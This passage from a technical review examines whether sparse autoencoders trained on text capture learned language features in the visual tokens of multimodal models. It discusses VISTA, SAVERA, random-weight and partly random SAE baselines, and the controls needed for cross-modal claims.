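Another possible explanation is that the two model families had different SAEs. The Gemma SAEs, from Gemma Scope, have 16,384 latents. The LLaMA SAEs, from He and colleagues' Llama Scope, have about 32,768 and were trained on the base version of the model. Switching from the base to the instruction-tuned model is probably not the problem, since it raised L0 on text significantly only at the last layer. A gap in L0 could appear only because these SAEs use a fixed threshold instead of TopK.

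The LLaMA SAEs are also much sparser on text, activating an average of 50 latents per token, or 0.15% of the dictionary, compared with 0.48% for the Gemma SAEs in Kravets and colleagues' figures. This makes their L0 more sensitive to vector length. Under the earlier simplified assumptions, doubling the length would multiply L0 by about 45 in the LLaMA SAEs and about 20 in the Gemma ones. Krojer and colleagues found extremely long visual tokens in a related LLaMA model, but Kravets and colleagues report no vector lengths, so it is unknown how much of the gap this effect explains.

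With DINOv2 and no penalty, the LLaMA version answered 41.0% of GQA questions correctly and the Gemma-2-2B version 43.5%. Both scored 76.6% on POPE. LLaMA therefore used its visual tokens about as well as Gemma-2-2B did, although the text SAEs fit those tokens badly at every layer. A model evidently doesn't need a good SAE fit to use an image. But LLaMA is about four times as large as Gemma-2-2B, and Gemma-2-9B scored 47.4% on GQA and 83.8% on POPE. The LLaMA adapter may have placed its tokens poorly, in which case the SAE mismatch reflects more than a measurement flaw.

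### Adding the SAE's error to the training loss

VISTA adds the text SAE's reconstruction error to the usual caption loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}} + \frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{\ell \in M} \lVert \mathrm{SAE}_\ell(e_v^{\,\ell}) - e_v^{\,\ell} \rVert_2^2.$$

The first term is the cross-entropy, which is low when the model assigns a high probability to the correct words. The second is the average error on the visual tokens $e_v^{\,\ell}$ over a set of layers $M$. The SAE and language model stay frozen, so training can reduce the two terms only by changing the adapter. Kravets and colleagues applied the penalty to the first five layers.

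With the penalty, visual tokens matched text in error and active fraction from the first layer in both LLaMA and Gemma. The match was also close on 500 unfamiliar, non-photographic images, including sketches, paintings and infographics. Visual tokens had an average error of 6.49, compared with 6.92 for text, and an active fraction of 0.42%, compared with 0.48%. In an SAE with 16,384 latents, that is about 69 active latents per visual token and 79 per text token.

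The low error is not independent evidence that the images now use language features, because the team trained the adapter to produce it. The fraction of active latents is only slightly more independent. The loss has no term for the number of active latents, but shortening the tokens' vectors would lower both the error and this fraction without making the vectors' directions more like text. Because the language model rescales its inputs, shortening them may reduce caption quality only slightly.

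Shorter vectors might also explain why the penalty improved most of LLaMA's benchmark scores. With DINOv2, its GQA accuracy rose from 41.0% to 51.6% and its POPE accuracy from 76.6% to 84.2%. Li and colleagues had obtained a smaller average gain just by normalising the length of visual tokens. Kravets and colleagues suggest that the penalty acts as a regulariser, a constraint that keeps training away from poor solutions. But for CLIP with Gemma-2-9B, the penalty lowered GQA accuracy from 49.6% to 44.2% and POPE accuracy from 83.1% to 76.4%.

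The match rate is a better test because neither part of the loss uses the labels. For DINOv2 with Gemma-2-2B, the rate roughly tripled on average across layers. LLaMA's rate rose to about the same level as Gemma's. In the comparison with non-photographic images, the rate was 63% on familiar pictures and 58% on unfamiliar ones, so the labels still fit most of the time.

Some of the threefold increase may come from the choice of latents. Venhoff and colleagues discarded latents that fire very often before picking the top three, while Kravets and colleagues describe taking the three strongest directly. Without the penalty, visual tokens with large norms could activate uninterpretable latents strongly enough to push meaningful ones out of the top three, which would lower the baseline for the increase.

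Tokens that are easier for a text SAE to reconstruct do not always activate latents with better-fitting labels. In a further experiment, extending the penalty to more layers raised the match rate at first. But applying it to all 26 layers of Gemma-2-2B lowered the match rate in the last layers, where the loss now directly rewarded lower reconstruction error. The match rate was still higher than in the model without a penalty.

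### Removing and replacing objects

To test whether the latents affect the output, Kravets and colleagues took 100 photographs from COCO in which the target object filled 2% to 30% of the picture. They edited only the visual tokens inside the object's annotated box:

$$v_{\text{removed}} = v - 10\,d_{\text{source}}, \qquad v_{\text{replaced}} = v + 10\,d_{\text{target}}.$$

Here $d$ is the decoder direction of a text latent, for example the one for "cat". Replacing a cat with a dog means adding the dog direction while leaving the cat direction in place. The team made these edits in the first three layers of the Gemma models and the first two of LLaMA, at every step of generating the answer. A judge model then scored each new description:

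- **0** if the edit failed. For a removal, this means that the description still mentions the object. For a replacement, it means that the new object is missing or the old one is still there.
- **1** if the edit worked but the description also gained details that are not in the picture.
- **2** if the edit worked and everything else in the description remained accurate.

The table gives the average scores. Localization was measured separately on 380 COCO images, with the penalty in place. For latents whose labels match an object in the image, it is the share of cases in which the most active visual token lies inside that object's bounding box.

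| Encoder | Language model | Localization | Removal, without → with penalty | Replacement, without → with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | Gemma-2-2B | 0.927 | 0.22 → 1.43 | 0.06 → 1.46 |
| DINOv2 | Gemma-2-9B | 0.918 | 0.22 → 1.46 | 0.04 → 1.49 |
| DINOv2 | LLaMA-3.1-8B | 0.913 | 0.00 → 1.29 | 0.02 → 1.56 |
| I-JEPA | Gemma-2-2B | 0.702 | 0.34 → 0.41 | 0.49 → 0.81 |
| I-JEPA | Gemma-2-9B | 0.717 | 0.27 → 0.43 | 0.13 → 0.91 |
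| I-JEPA | LLaMA-3.1-8B | 0.770 | 0.10 → 0.73 | 0.04 → 1.08 |
| CLIP | Gemma-2-2B | 0.201 | 0.46 → 0.40 | 0.38 → 0.18 |
| CLIP | Gemma-2-9B | 0.642 | 0.12 → 0.36 | 0.03 → 0.62 |
| CLIP | LLaMA-3.1-8B | 0.261 | 0.00 → 0.08 | 0.02 → 0.18 |

The DINOv2 results are strong evidence that a direction learned from text can control how the model describes part of an image. With Gemma-2-2B and the penalty, 87 of 100 replacements succeeded, and 59 of them left the rest of the description accurate. A replacement is unlikely to happen by accident, because the description must name a particular new object and drop the old one.

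Removal is easier to achieve just by damaging the tokens, so a random edit of the same size might also make an object disappear. Of the 100 removals with the same model, 96 removed the object from the description, but 49 also added something that was not there. When Kravets and colleagues removed a cat from a couch, the model described a person in a white shirt sitting on it. They explain that subtracting a direction leaves a gap, which the language model fills with something plausible.

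### What the comparison without the penalty tests

The jump from 0.06 to 1.46 could mean that the edits depend on the tokens having the right features, but it could also come from a change in the tokens' length. The team used a coefficient of 10 in both conditions, and a fixed edit turns a long vector less than a short one. If the penalty shortened the visual tokens, the edits would have become stronger even if the tokens still represented the same things. Setting the coefficient in proportion to each model's average token length would rule this out.

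The edits were also all made in the earliest layers. In a Gemma model trained without the penalty, visual tokens do not fit the text SAEs at those layers, so the same edits should fail there if Venhoff and colleagues are right. Testing their claim that visual tokens map onto language features in later layers would require editing an ordinary Gemma model around layer 18. A failure at that depth would still be hard to interpret, because the question and answer tokens may already contain the information about the object.

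VISTA therefore answers a somewhat different question from the original experiment. It shows that an adapter can be trained to place images on text features that the language model responds to. Ordinary caption training apparently does not do this in the early layers of these models.

### CLIP: matched sparsity without local control

The sparsity test is least informative about the effect of an edit when the encoder is CLIP. Kravets and colleagues write that the penalty produces immediate alignment "across all architectures" and that interpretability transfers successfully with every encoder. For CLIP, they show the error and sparsity curves only as plots. If those curves converge as described, the CLIP tokens in Gemma-2-2B have about the same sparsity as text from the first layer, yet editing them works no better than before. The average removal score went from 0.46 to 0.40, a difference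 small enough to be noise with 100 images. The average replacement score fell from 0.38 to 0.18, and the number of successful replacements fell from 22 to 11.

Localization probably explains most of this. In that model, only 20.1% of the most active tokens for an object lay on the object. Randomly chosen tokens would do as well if the average box covered a fifth of the image. CLIP was trained to match whole images with whole captions, which gave it little incentive to keep information about an object at the object's position. If the evidence for a cat is spread over the background, editing the tokens inside the cat's box leaves much of it unchanged. DINOv2's training rewards preserving local detail, and its localization score was 92.7%.

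The full set of results supports this explanation. Across the nine models trained with the penalty, the correlation between localization and the replacement score is 0.96. This correlation comes mostly from differences between three encoders, but the pattern also appears within two of them. CLIP has much better localization and a much higher replacement score with Gemma-2-9B than with the other language models. I-JEPA's replacement scores also rise with its localization. The correlation is lower for removal, about 0.80.

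The CLIP result shows that matched sparsity at a position does not guarantee control over the content of that position. It does not show that the language features are absent or have no effect. When the team steered every CLIP token at once, the output changed, but the model began to describe things unrelated to the picture, such as a person in a blue jacket beside a fence. The active fraction cannot reveal this lack of control over position, because it would be the same if all the visual tokens in an image swapped places.

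VISTA with DINOv2 scored 35% higher on removal and 47% higher on replacement than the best method that edits the image encoder itself. But the encoder-editing methods used CLIP, and they scored up to 1.06 on removal and 0.99 on replacement, whereas VISTA with CLIP and Gemma-2-2B scored 0.40 and 0.18. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much of the advantage comes from VISTA and how much from DINOv2.

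### The same direction in text

An edit could in principle work by pushing the language model towards a word, without changing how it interprets the image. Kravets and colleagues checked this on one photograph of a cat on a couch, using a direction that subtracts "cat" and adds "dog":

| Where the edit was made | What the model described |
|---|---|
| Visual tokens | A dog on a couch with a pillow |
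| Text tokens, no image | A dog running in a park |
| Text tokens, image present | A dog playing in the grass next to a cat |

The third condition is the useful comparison, because a model without an image would have had no information about the couch. Editing the text introduced a dog but left the cat and changed the scene, whereas editing the visual tokens replaced the cat with a dog and preserved the surroundings. The location of the edit clearly matters in this example, but the direction brings up the concept of a dog in both modalities, as expected of a shared feature. A single photograph cannot establish how often this happens.

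*Textual Steering Vectors Can Improve Visual Understanding in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) derives vectors for spatial relations, counts, attributes and objects from a language model's activations on short sentences, using SAEs as one of three extraction methods. Applying these vectors to multimodal models can improve performance on visual tasks, which also suggests that images and text have something in common inside the model.

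### Steering with latents trained on images

Well-labelled latents do not always give this kind of control. *Large Multi-modal Models Can Interpret Features in Large Multi-modal Models* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) trained a TopK SAE on both image and text activations at layer 25 of an 8-billion-parameter LLaVA-NeXT model. The SAE had 131,072 latents, with 256 active per token. A larger vision-language model labelled each latent based on the image regions that activated it most.

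The labels were reasonably good. A separate segmentation model marked the parts of each image that fit the label. The overlap between these parts and the regions where the latent fired, measured as shared area divided by combined area, averaged 0.20, against 0.005 for randomly chosen images. In a small check, human experts judged that 75% of all labels matched the highlighted regions, and that 85% of the labels for objects did.

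Steering worked much less often. The team showed the model a plain white image, asked what it could see, and set one object latent to a fixed value on all tokens. Only 11 of 100 object latents changed the answer. Zhang and colleagues note that such results depend heavily on the prompt and that other features may suppress the effect. The layer may also matter, because a change at layer 25 of 32 leaves few layers to act on it. A white image also contains no object for the model to reinterpret, whereas Kravets and colleagues edited patches that already contained one. Still, a latent can accurately track an object in images without visibly affecting the model's answer.

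Some latents did link images and text. One fired on pictures of people eating and on the printed word "hungry". When Zhang and colleagues set it to a high value and asked the model for a story about two characters, without an image, the story turned to greed. The connection is broad, closer to appetite than to eating.

### Shared latents as a measure of grounding

In *Reducing Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs with Modality-Aware Sparse Autoencoders*, Liang, Hartvigsen and colleagues (2026) train an SAE with separate groups of latents for visual tokens and text tokens, and a third group that both can activate. Each token activates a fixed number of latents from its own group and a fixed number from the shared group. An extra training loss encourages each shared latent's values on an image and its text to correlate, and discourages different latents from duplicating each other.

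They score a response by the share of its shared latents that the image also activates:

$$\text{grounding} = \frac{|S_V \cap S_T|}{|S_T|},$$

where $S_V$ and $S_T$ are the sets of shared latents that fire on at least one visual token and at least one response token. If a response activates 40 shared latents and the image activates 30 of them, the score is 0.75. On 500 COCO images, objects that were really in the picture had significantly higher scores than objects the model had made up, in all three models tested.

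The team then used the score to choose the better of two responses and trained the models to prefer it. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, the share of responses mentioning at least one nonexistent object fell from 52.7% to 18.7% on the Object HalBench benchmark. With preferences from a language-model judge, it fell only to 43.7%. Part of the gain came from shorter responses, since the share of real objects mentioned on another benchmark, AMBER, dropped from 51.8% to 48.0%. When the model generated its own candidate responses, which differed less in length, the hallucination rate was 23.0% and object coverage was 51.0%, compared with 42.3% and 50.8% for the judge-trained version. Shorter answers therefore do not explain most of the advantage.

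This is useful evidence that overlap between image and text latents tracks whether a description is accurate. The training changed the language model's weights and used the SAE only to choose examples, so it did not intervene on the latents. Liang and colleagues also trained their SAE to align the modalities, so their results do not show that an ordinary text SAE would give an equally good signal.

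### Separating sparsity from alignment

*SAVERA*, which joins a frozen DINOv2 encoder to the frozen language model Vicuna-7B, comes closest to testing sparsity and alignment separately. Its shared encoder has 16,384 latents and a target of 64 active per token. The team compared a connector without sparse codes, one with shared sparse codes, and one that also had an explicit loss for aligning images with captions. These figures come from versions without the paper's later fusion module:

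| Connector | Caption score (CIDEr) | Captions with a nonexistent object | Correlation of the same latent on image and text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 0.456 | 18.5% | not applicable |
| Shared sparse codes | 0.462 | 17.9% | 0.15 |
| Shared sparse codes with alignment | 0.501 | 13.7% | 0.56 |

Encoding both modalities with the same sparse latents made almost no difference to the captions. The modalities shared a dictionary and a sparsity target but not much meaning, since a given latent had only weakly related values on an image and its caption. Most of the improvement came when the loss explicitly required corresponding latents to respond similarly.

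The paper also tests whether cross-modal links between latents have an effect, using controls that the VISTA experiments lack. For each of 13 concepts, the team selected visual latents that correlated with the concept's text latents and edited four of them on 128 patches. They compared these edits with edits to latents chosen from shuffled correlations, adjusting the strength so that both changed the decoded visual features by the same amount. At the milder setting, edits based on the real correlations raised the concept's mean reciprocal rank, which measures how near the top of a ranked list it appears, by 0.27. Edits based on the shuffled correlations lowered it by 0.03.

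The effect on generated captions was smaller but still specific. Choosing latents by their real correlations raised mentions of the target object by 5.1 percentage points, compared with 0.4 for shuffled correlations and 0.2 for random latents. Accuracy on questions about the target rose by 3.5 points, compared with 0.2 and 0.1 for the same two controls. The controls involved the same amount of change, so general disruption cannot account for the difference.

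Location mattered here too. Disturbing the visual features on an object's own patches reduced the share of responses mentioning it from 65.2% to 45.2%, while disturbing an equal area of background reduced it only to 63.4%, and disturbing other objects to 59.9%. Like VISTA's best results, these come from DINOv2, which keeps much of an object's information at its own position. The latents were also trained on both images and text, so the results show that aligned features can guide a frozen language model, but not that the model's own text features would have done so without that training.

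## Random baselines for reconstruction, labels and edits

Researchers use reconstruction error, text labels and edits to show that active latents correspond to features the language model has learned, which L0 alone cannot show. But all three measures can give good scores even when little or nothing has been learned. Researchers have tested this by training SAEs on language models with random weights, and by fixing part of an SAE at random values. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, note that these tests challenge different things. If an SAE trained on a random language model scores well, the measure does not separate what a model learned from structure already in the text and the architecture. If a partly random SAE scores well, the measure does not depend on finding the right directions.

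### Autoencoders trained on random language models

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained TopK SAEs with 32 active latents on Pythia, a family of open language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained the same kind of SAE on several random versions of each model. In one, they redrew every weight from a normal distribution with the mean and variance of the original weight matrix. In another, they kept the trained word embeddings and redrew the rest. A third was the model before any training. As a negative control, they fed the trained model fresh noise in place of each word's embedding, so that a word had a different vector each time it appeared.

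For each SAE, a language model wrote labels for 100 latents and then used them to tell correctly highlighted tokens from incorrectly highlighted ones. In the largest model, the labels' scores for trained and random weights overlapped, while the noise control stayed near chance. The gap in label quality between trained and random weights was wider in the smaller models. Reconstruction scores were often similar for trained and random weights.

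Every SAE had an L0 of 32 by construction, and 32 active latents often reconstructed a random model's activations about as well as a trained model's. The random models therefore passed a version of the sparsity test. Reconstruction error also tended to fall from layer to layer in both random and trained models, so falling error on visual tokens is weak evidence of learned features unless the gap between visual tokens and text also closes.

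Heap and colleagues did find a measure that separates the models. For each latent, they took the passages on which it fires most strongly and computed the share $p_t$ of its total activation that falls on each vocabulary token $t$. The entropy

$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log p_t$$

is low if the latent fires on only one or two different tokens. With base-2 logarithms, a latent that fires only on "dog" has an entropy of 0, and one that fires equally on "dog", "puppy", "hound" and "terrier" has an entropy of 2. In the trained models, entropy rose with depth, as one would expect if later layers represent more abstract concepts. In the random models it was generally lower, and the latents did not become more complex with depth. The noise control had high entropy too, so a high value suggests abstraction only when the label also scores well.

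In the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, one commenter pointed out that a latent for a single token is the easiest kind to label, which helps explain the similar label scores. In 2023, Anthropic ran a similar check on a one-layer model with random weights. Many latents fired on single tokens such as "span" or "file", but the researchers could not find sensible interpretations for the others.

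Entropy would also help interpret the latents that fire on visual tokens. The "cloud" latent responded both to cloud computing and to photographs of the sky, which suggests that it matches a word more than a concept. If most matching latents have low entropy on text, the visual tokens may mainly resemble word embeddings, and even a random network could preserve some of that resemblance.

Heap and colleagues offer two hypotheses for why random networks look sparse. One is that they preserve sparse structure that is already in the input. Suppose that an input vector is $x = Dz + \varepsilon$, where $z$ is a sparse code, the columns of $D$ are its directions and $\varepsilon$ is noise. Multiplying by a random weight matrix $W$ gives

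$$Wx = (WD)z + W\varepsilon.$$

The directions change but the code $z$ does not, so an SAE could still describe the result with as few latents. The other hypothesis is that random networks add sparse-looking structure. In a toy experiment, the team fed a random two-layer network either sparse data or Gaussian noise. SAEs described the outputs from sparse data only slightly more sparsely than the outputs from noise, although the inputs differed much more. Word vectors also became easier to describe sparsely after passing through such a network. The team leaves open which mechanism matters more in full-sized models.

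The problem also occurs outside language models. *What does the Particle Transformer know about QCD?* (2026) trained SAEs on a particle-physics model, on an untrained copy, and on activations with each coordinate shuffled separately across inputs. Standard quality scores did not distinguish the real model from the two baselines.

In *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders*, Farnik, Lawson and colleagues (2025) found a different kind of sparsity that does depend on training. They trained one SAE on the input of an MLP and another on its output, while penalising how strongly each output latent depends on each input latent. With this penalty, each output latent depended on far fewer input latents in trained models than in random ones. Sparse connections between latents may therefore be better evidence of learning than sparse activity.

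These results do not apply directly to the cross-modal test, because Heap and colleagues scored each SAE on the kind of activations it was trained on, whereas Venhoff and colleagues ran text SAEs on visual tokens, which are harder to fit. But Venhoff and colleagues' argument assumes that the text SAE's latents represent the model's learned features, and good scores on text are not enough to establish that. Heap and colleagues claim only that these average scores do not show that SAEs find more in trained models than in random ones.

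### Autoencoders with random parts

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) began with artificial data whose true features they knew. Each vector had 100 entries and combined about 20 of 3,200 features. They trained SAEs with the correct settings, 3,200 latents and an L0 of 20, and checked how closely the nearest latent matched each feature's direction.

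When all features were equally common, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka (a design with nested dictionaries) explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost no features. In the more realistic case, where some features were far more common than others, they explained about 71% of the variance but recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, nearly all of them common. In this case, the most common 8% of features accounted for about 55% of all feature activations. This helps explain how an SAE can reconstruct a typical input fairly well without having a latent for most of the rare features.

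TopK was the exception, recovering 99.9% of features in the equal-frequency case and 43% in the other. It also did best on an artificial benchmark with correlated features. Its success probably depends on choosing $k$ well. Lamsiyah and colleagues cite another synthetic experiment in which TopK's recovery fell from 98.4% at $k = 20$ to 23.4% at $k = 50$. TopK's success is awkward for the sparsity test because TopK is the only design whose L0 cannot show a difference between images and text.

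The team then trained SAEs on Gemma-2-2B with part of each SAE fixed or nearly fixed at random values. These are the results for BatchTopK at layer 12, with an L0 of 160:

| SAE | What stays random | Explained variance | Probing accuracy, one latent | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | Nothing | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Frozen decoder | Latent directions | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
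| Soft-frozen decoder | Directions, within a cosine of 0.8 of their start | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Frozen encoder | Encoder weights | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

Probing tests whether the single most predictive latent can classify texts, for example by sentiment. Causal editing replaces some of the latents for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo" and checks whether the model then places Paris in Japan while its answers about other facts, such as the language spoken in Paris, stay the same.

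In the paper's headline comparison, partly random SAEs score 0.87 against 0.90 for trained SAEs on label quality, 0.69 against 0.72 on probing and 0.73 against 0.72 on editing. The partly random scores come from different baselines, and no single baseline in the table matches the trained SAE on every measure. The frozen decoder is close in probing but well behind in editing, and the reverse is true of the soft-frozen decoder.

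The soft-frozen SAE is also only partly random. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point equals 0.8 times the start plus 0.6 times a perpendicular direction, which can be set freely during training. A latent can therefore reach a cosine of about 0.6 with almost any feature, whereas two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a given true direction has practically no chance of lying within the allowed range of any latent, but a latent could still approximate that direction well enough to be useful.

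The soft-frozen SAE's high label score is not very surprising either, because labels describe when a latent fires, which depends on the encoder, and this SAE trains its encoder normally. The frozen encoder is a harder test of label quality. Only about 30% of its latents scored above 0.7, compared with a score of 0.5 for guessing, though that is still a substantial minority for latents with random encoder weights.

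The editing scores average how often the target fact changes and how often the other facts stay the same, so an edit that does nothing would score about 0.5. At layer 19 of Gemma, the fully trained SAE scored 0.512 and the baselines scored 0.49 to 0.51. In Llama-3-8B, one frozen SAE that explained none of the variance scored 0.485, compared with 0.527 for the trained version. These similar scores mostly show that none of the SAEs edited the facts well. The result at layer 12 of Gemma is more informative because the trained and soft-frozen SAEs both scored well above 0.5.

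Noise could also explain some of these small gaps. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, repeated the standard tests five times on one fixed SAE and estimated how far apart two single scores must be for the difference to be reliable. The threshold was 0.016 for label quality, 0.035 for probing with one latent and 0.004 for the editing score. By this standard, trained SAEs have reliably better labels, but the difference in probing could be noise. The editing gap of about 0.01 exceeds its threshold, but that threshold doesn't account for differences between training runs. In Korznikov and colleagues' experiment, the trained SAE's editing score had a standard deviation of 0.049 across three runs.

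Trained SAEs did significantly better than frozen SAEs in all 30 cases for explained variance, in 21 of 30 for probing and in 20 of 30 for editing. With only three runs per SAE, a non-significant difference is weak evidence that the two are equally good.

The first version of *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* concluded that current SAEs "do not reliably decompose models' internal mechanisms". The revised version limits its criticism to the evaluation methods, which fits the evidence better. Korznikov and colleagues also treat TopK's success on artificial data as an artefact, because its frozen versions remained competitive on real activations. But that result is not evidence that TopK failed to find the true features if the standard measures cannot detect whether an SAE has found them.

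*Where You Measure Decides What You Measure* (2026), which evaluates SAEs by deleting latents, comes closest to a published reply. On its measure, a trained dictionary scored 2.1 times as high as an untrained one but only 1.19 times as high as one with a soft-frozen decoder. Most of the advantage therefore came from training the encoder, and its size depended on how tightly the researchers froze the decoder.

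Trained SAEs have a clearer advantage in some other tasks. *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching* (2026) compares a trained SAE with a random dictionary of the same width and average sparsity on matching tasks in areas such as formal mathematics, code and biomedicine. The trained SAE was significantly better in 16 of 17 comparisons and tied in the other. Matching related items is closer to the image-text question than labelling single latents is, although the items matched here were all text or symbols.

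Deleting matched latents in vision models also separates trained SAEs from random ones. In *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, Karl Li (2026) trained several SAEs on DINOv2 and SigLIP from different random seeds and paired latents with similar directions. He deleted each latent and its partner separately and compared the changes in the vision encoder's output. The two changes were nearly the same in 12% to 70% of pairs, depending on the model, layer and SAE size. No pair matched this closely in SAEs with random decoder directions. The same was true when he kept the directions but reassigned the SAE's encoder weights, so two latents can share a direction exactly without having the same effect.

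### How often a label fits by chance

The match rate needs its own baseline because an image counts as a match if any of its three labels fits. If a random label fitted a random image 10% of the time and the three labels were independent, 27% of images would match by chance. This rate would be 10% if the three labels always fitted the same images, and 30% if no two ever fitted the same image. Labels such as "people" or "outdoor scenes" fit many photographs, so the chance level depends on which latents reach the top three.

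If $c$ is the chance level and a share $g$ of images have a genuine match, the observed rate is

$$M = g + (1-g)c, \qquad \text{so} \qquad g = \frac{M - c}{1 - c}.$$

Kravets and colleagues reported a match rate of 63% on familiar pictures with their penalty. If the chance level were 27%, only 49% of images would have a genuine match. For chance alone to produce the 63% match rate, a random label would have to fit 28% of images. That rate seems high for a judge that looks for strong matches, but nobody has measured it.

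The chance level could also change from layer to layer. Heap and colleagues' entropy result suggests that latents in later layers are less tied to single words, so their labels may be broader. Broader labels would fit more images by accident, which could explain part of the steep rise in match rate near layer 18. Venhoff and colleagues' text-only baseline can't rule this out, because it estimates how high the match rate could go when the answer appears in words, not the rate expected by chance. Showing the judge mismatched images for 1,000 examples per layer would measure a chance level of 27% to within about three percentage points.

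### Controls for a cross-modal claim

Five controls would make it much clearer whether image tokens use learned language features:

| Control | Procedure | Artefact it can expose |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled images | Keep the labels but show the judge a different picture | Labels that fit almost anything |
| Random latents of equal frequency | Replace the chosen latents with others that fire about as often | Results that do not depend on which latents one picks |
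| Randomized language model | Redraw the model's weights and train new SAEs on its text activations | Convergence caused by the architecture |
| Untrained adapter | Use a random linear map with outputs of the same typical length | Convergence that needs no training on images |
| Several SAEs | Repeat with other random seeds, widths and L0 values | Results that hold for only one dictionary |

Venhoff and colleagues report none of the five. Other cross-modal studies include approximations of some of them. Zhang and colleagues used random images as a baseline for how well a latent's label fits the regions where it fires. The SAVERA experiments used shuffled pairings and random latents as controls for edits. Krojer and colleagues took a measurement after only 100 steps of adapter training, which is close to an untrained baseline. Papadimitriou and colleagues trained five SAEs on joint image-text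 embeddings, but that does not show whether results for visual tokens in a language model hold across text SAEs.

The randomized language model is the hardest control to find in this literature and the hardest to run. The original text SAEs would almost certainly fit a random model's activations badly, so researchers would need to train new ones at every layer. They also could not train a useful adapter with the caption loss, because a random language model cannot write captions. They could instead keep the trained adapter and word embeddings and randomize only the layers' weights. If visual tokens still approached text in L0 and reconstruction error at around the same depth as in the trained model, the accumulation of layer outputs would probably explain the convergence, as in the earlier example where a difference in vector length shrank from layer to layer.

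An untrained adapter keeps the real language model and its SAEs, so testing it takes much less compute. L0 and reconstruction error might still converge if Gemma's layers make any unfamiliar vector look more like text. But the match rate should fall to the level for shuffled images, because the adapter hasn't been trained to connect the picture to the right words. If the match rate stayed high, the labels would be too broad or the judge too lenient.

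A test of several SAEs should include some with random parts. Korznikov and colleagues also compared trained and random SAEs on CLIP by inspecting the images that activated each latent. Some trained latents were clearer at two of the four layers, but many at the other two were ambiguous. Measuring agreement between runs also requires a random baseline. *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* reports that, with limited training, reconstruction can appear to have converged while the latents' directions agree across runs barely more than random directions would.

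Edits need a further precaution. If researchers change an SAE code from $z$ to $z'$ and replace the original vector $h$ with the decoder's output, they also delete everything that the SAE failed to reconstruct. Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend adding only the difference between the two decoded codes:

$$h' = h + D(z' - z).$$

Kravets and colleagues' edits avoid this problem because they add a direction straight to the visual token. But even a well-controlled edit may work through a mechanism the model does not normally use. Lamsiyah and colleagues cite a case in which the edited direction had two parts. One tracked the concept but did not affect the output, while the other was normally inactive but could change the answer. Replacing a cat with a dog is therefore better evidence that the direction can control the description than evidence of how the model normally recognises dogs.

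Researchers could avoid depending on an SAE by checking whether an image and its caption activate the same neurons. This would work best if most neurons represent a single concept, because a neuron that responds to several unrelated concepts could fire on the image and the caption for different reasons. Researchers would still need mismatched captions to find out how much overlap to expect by chance.
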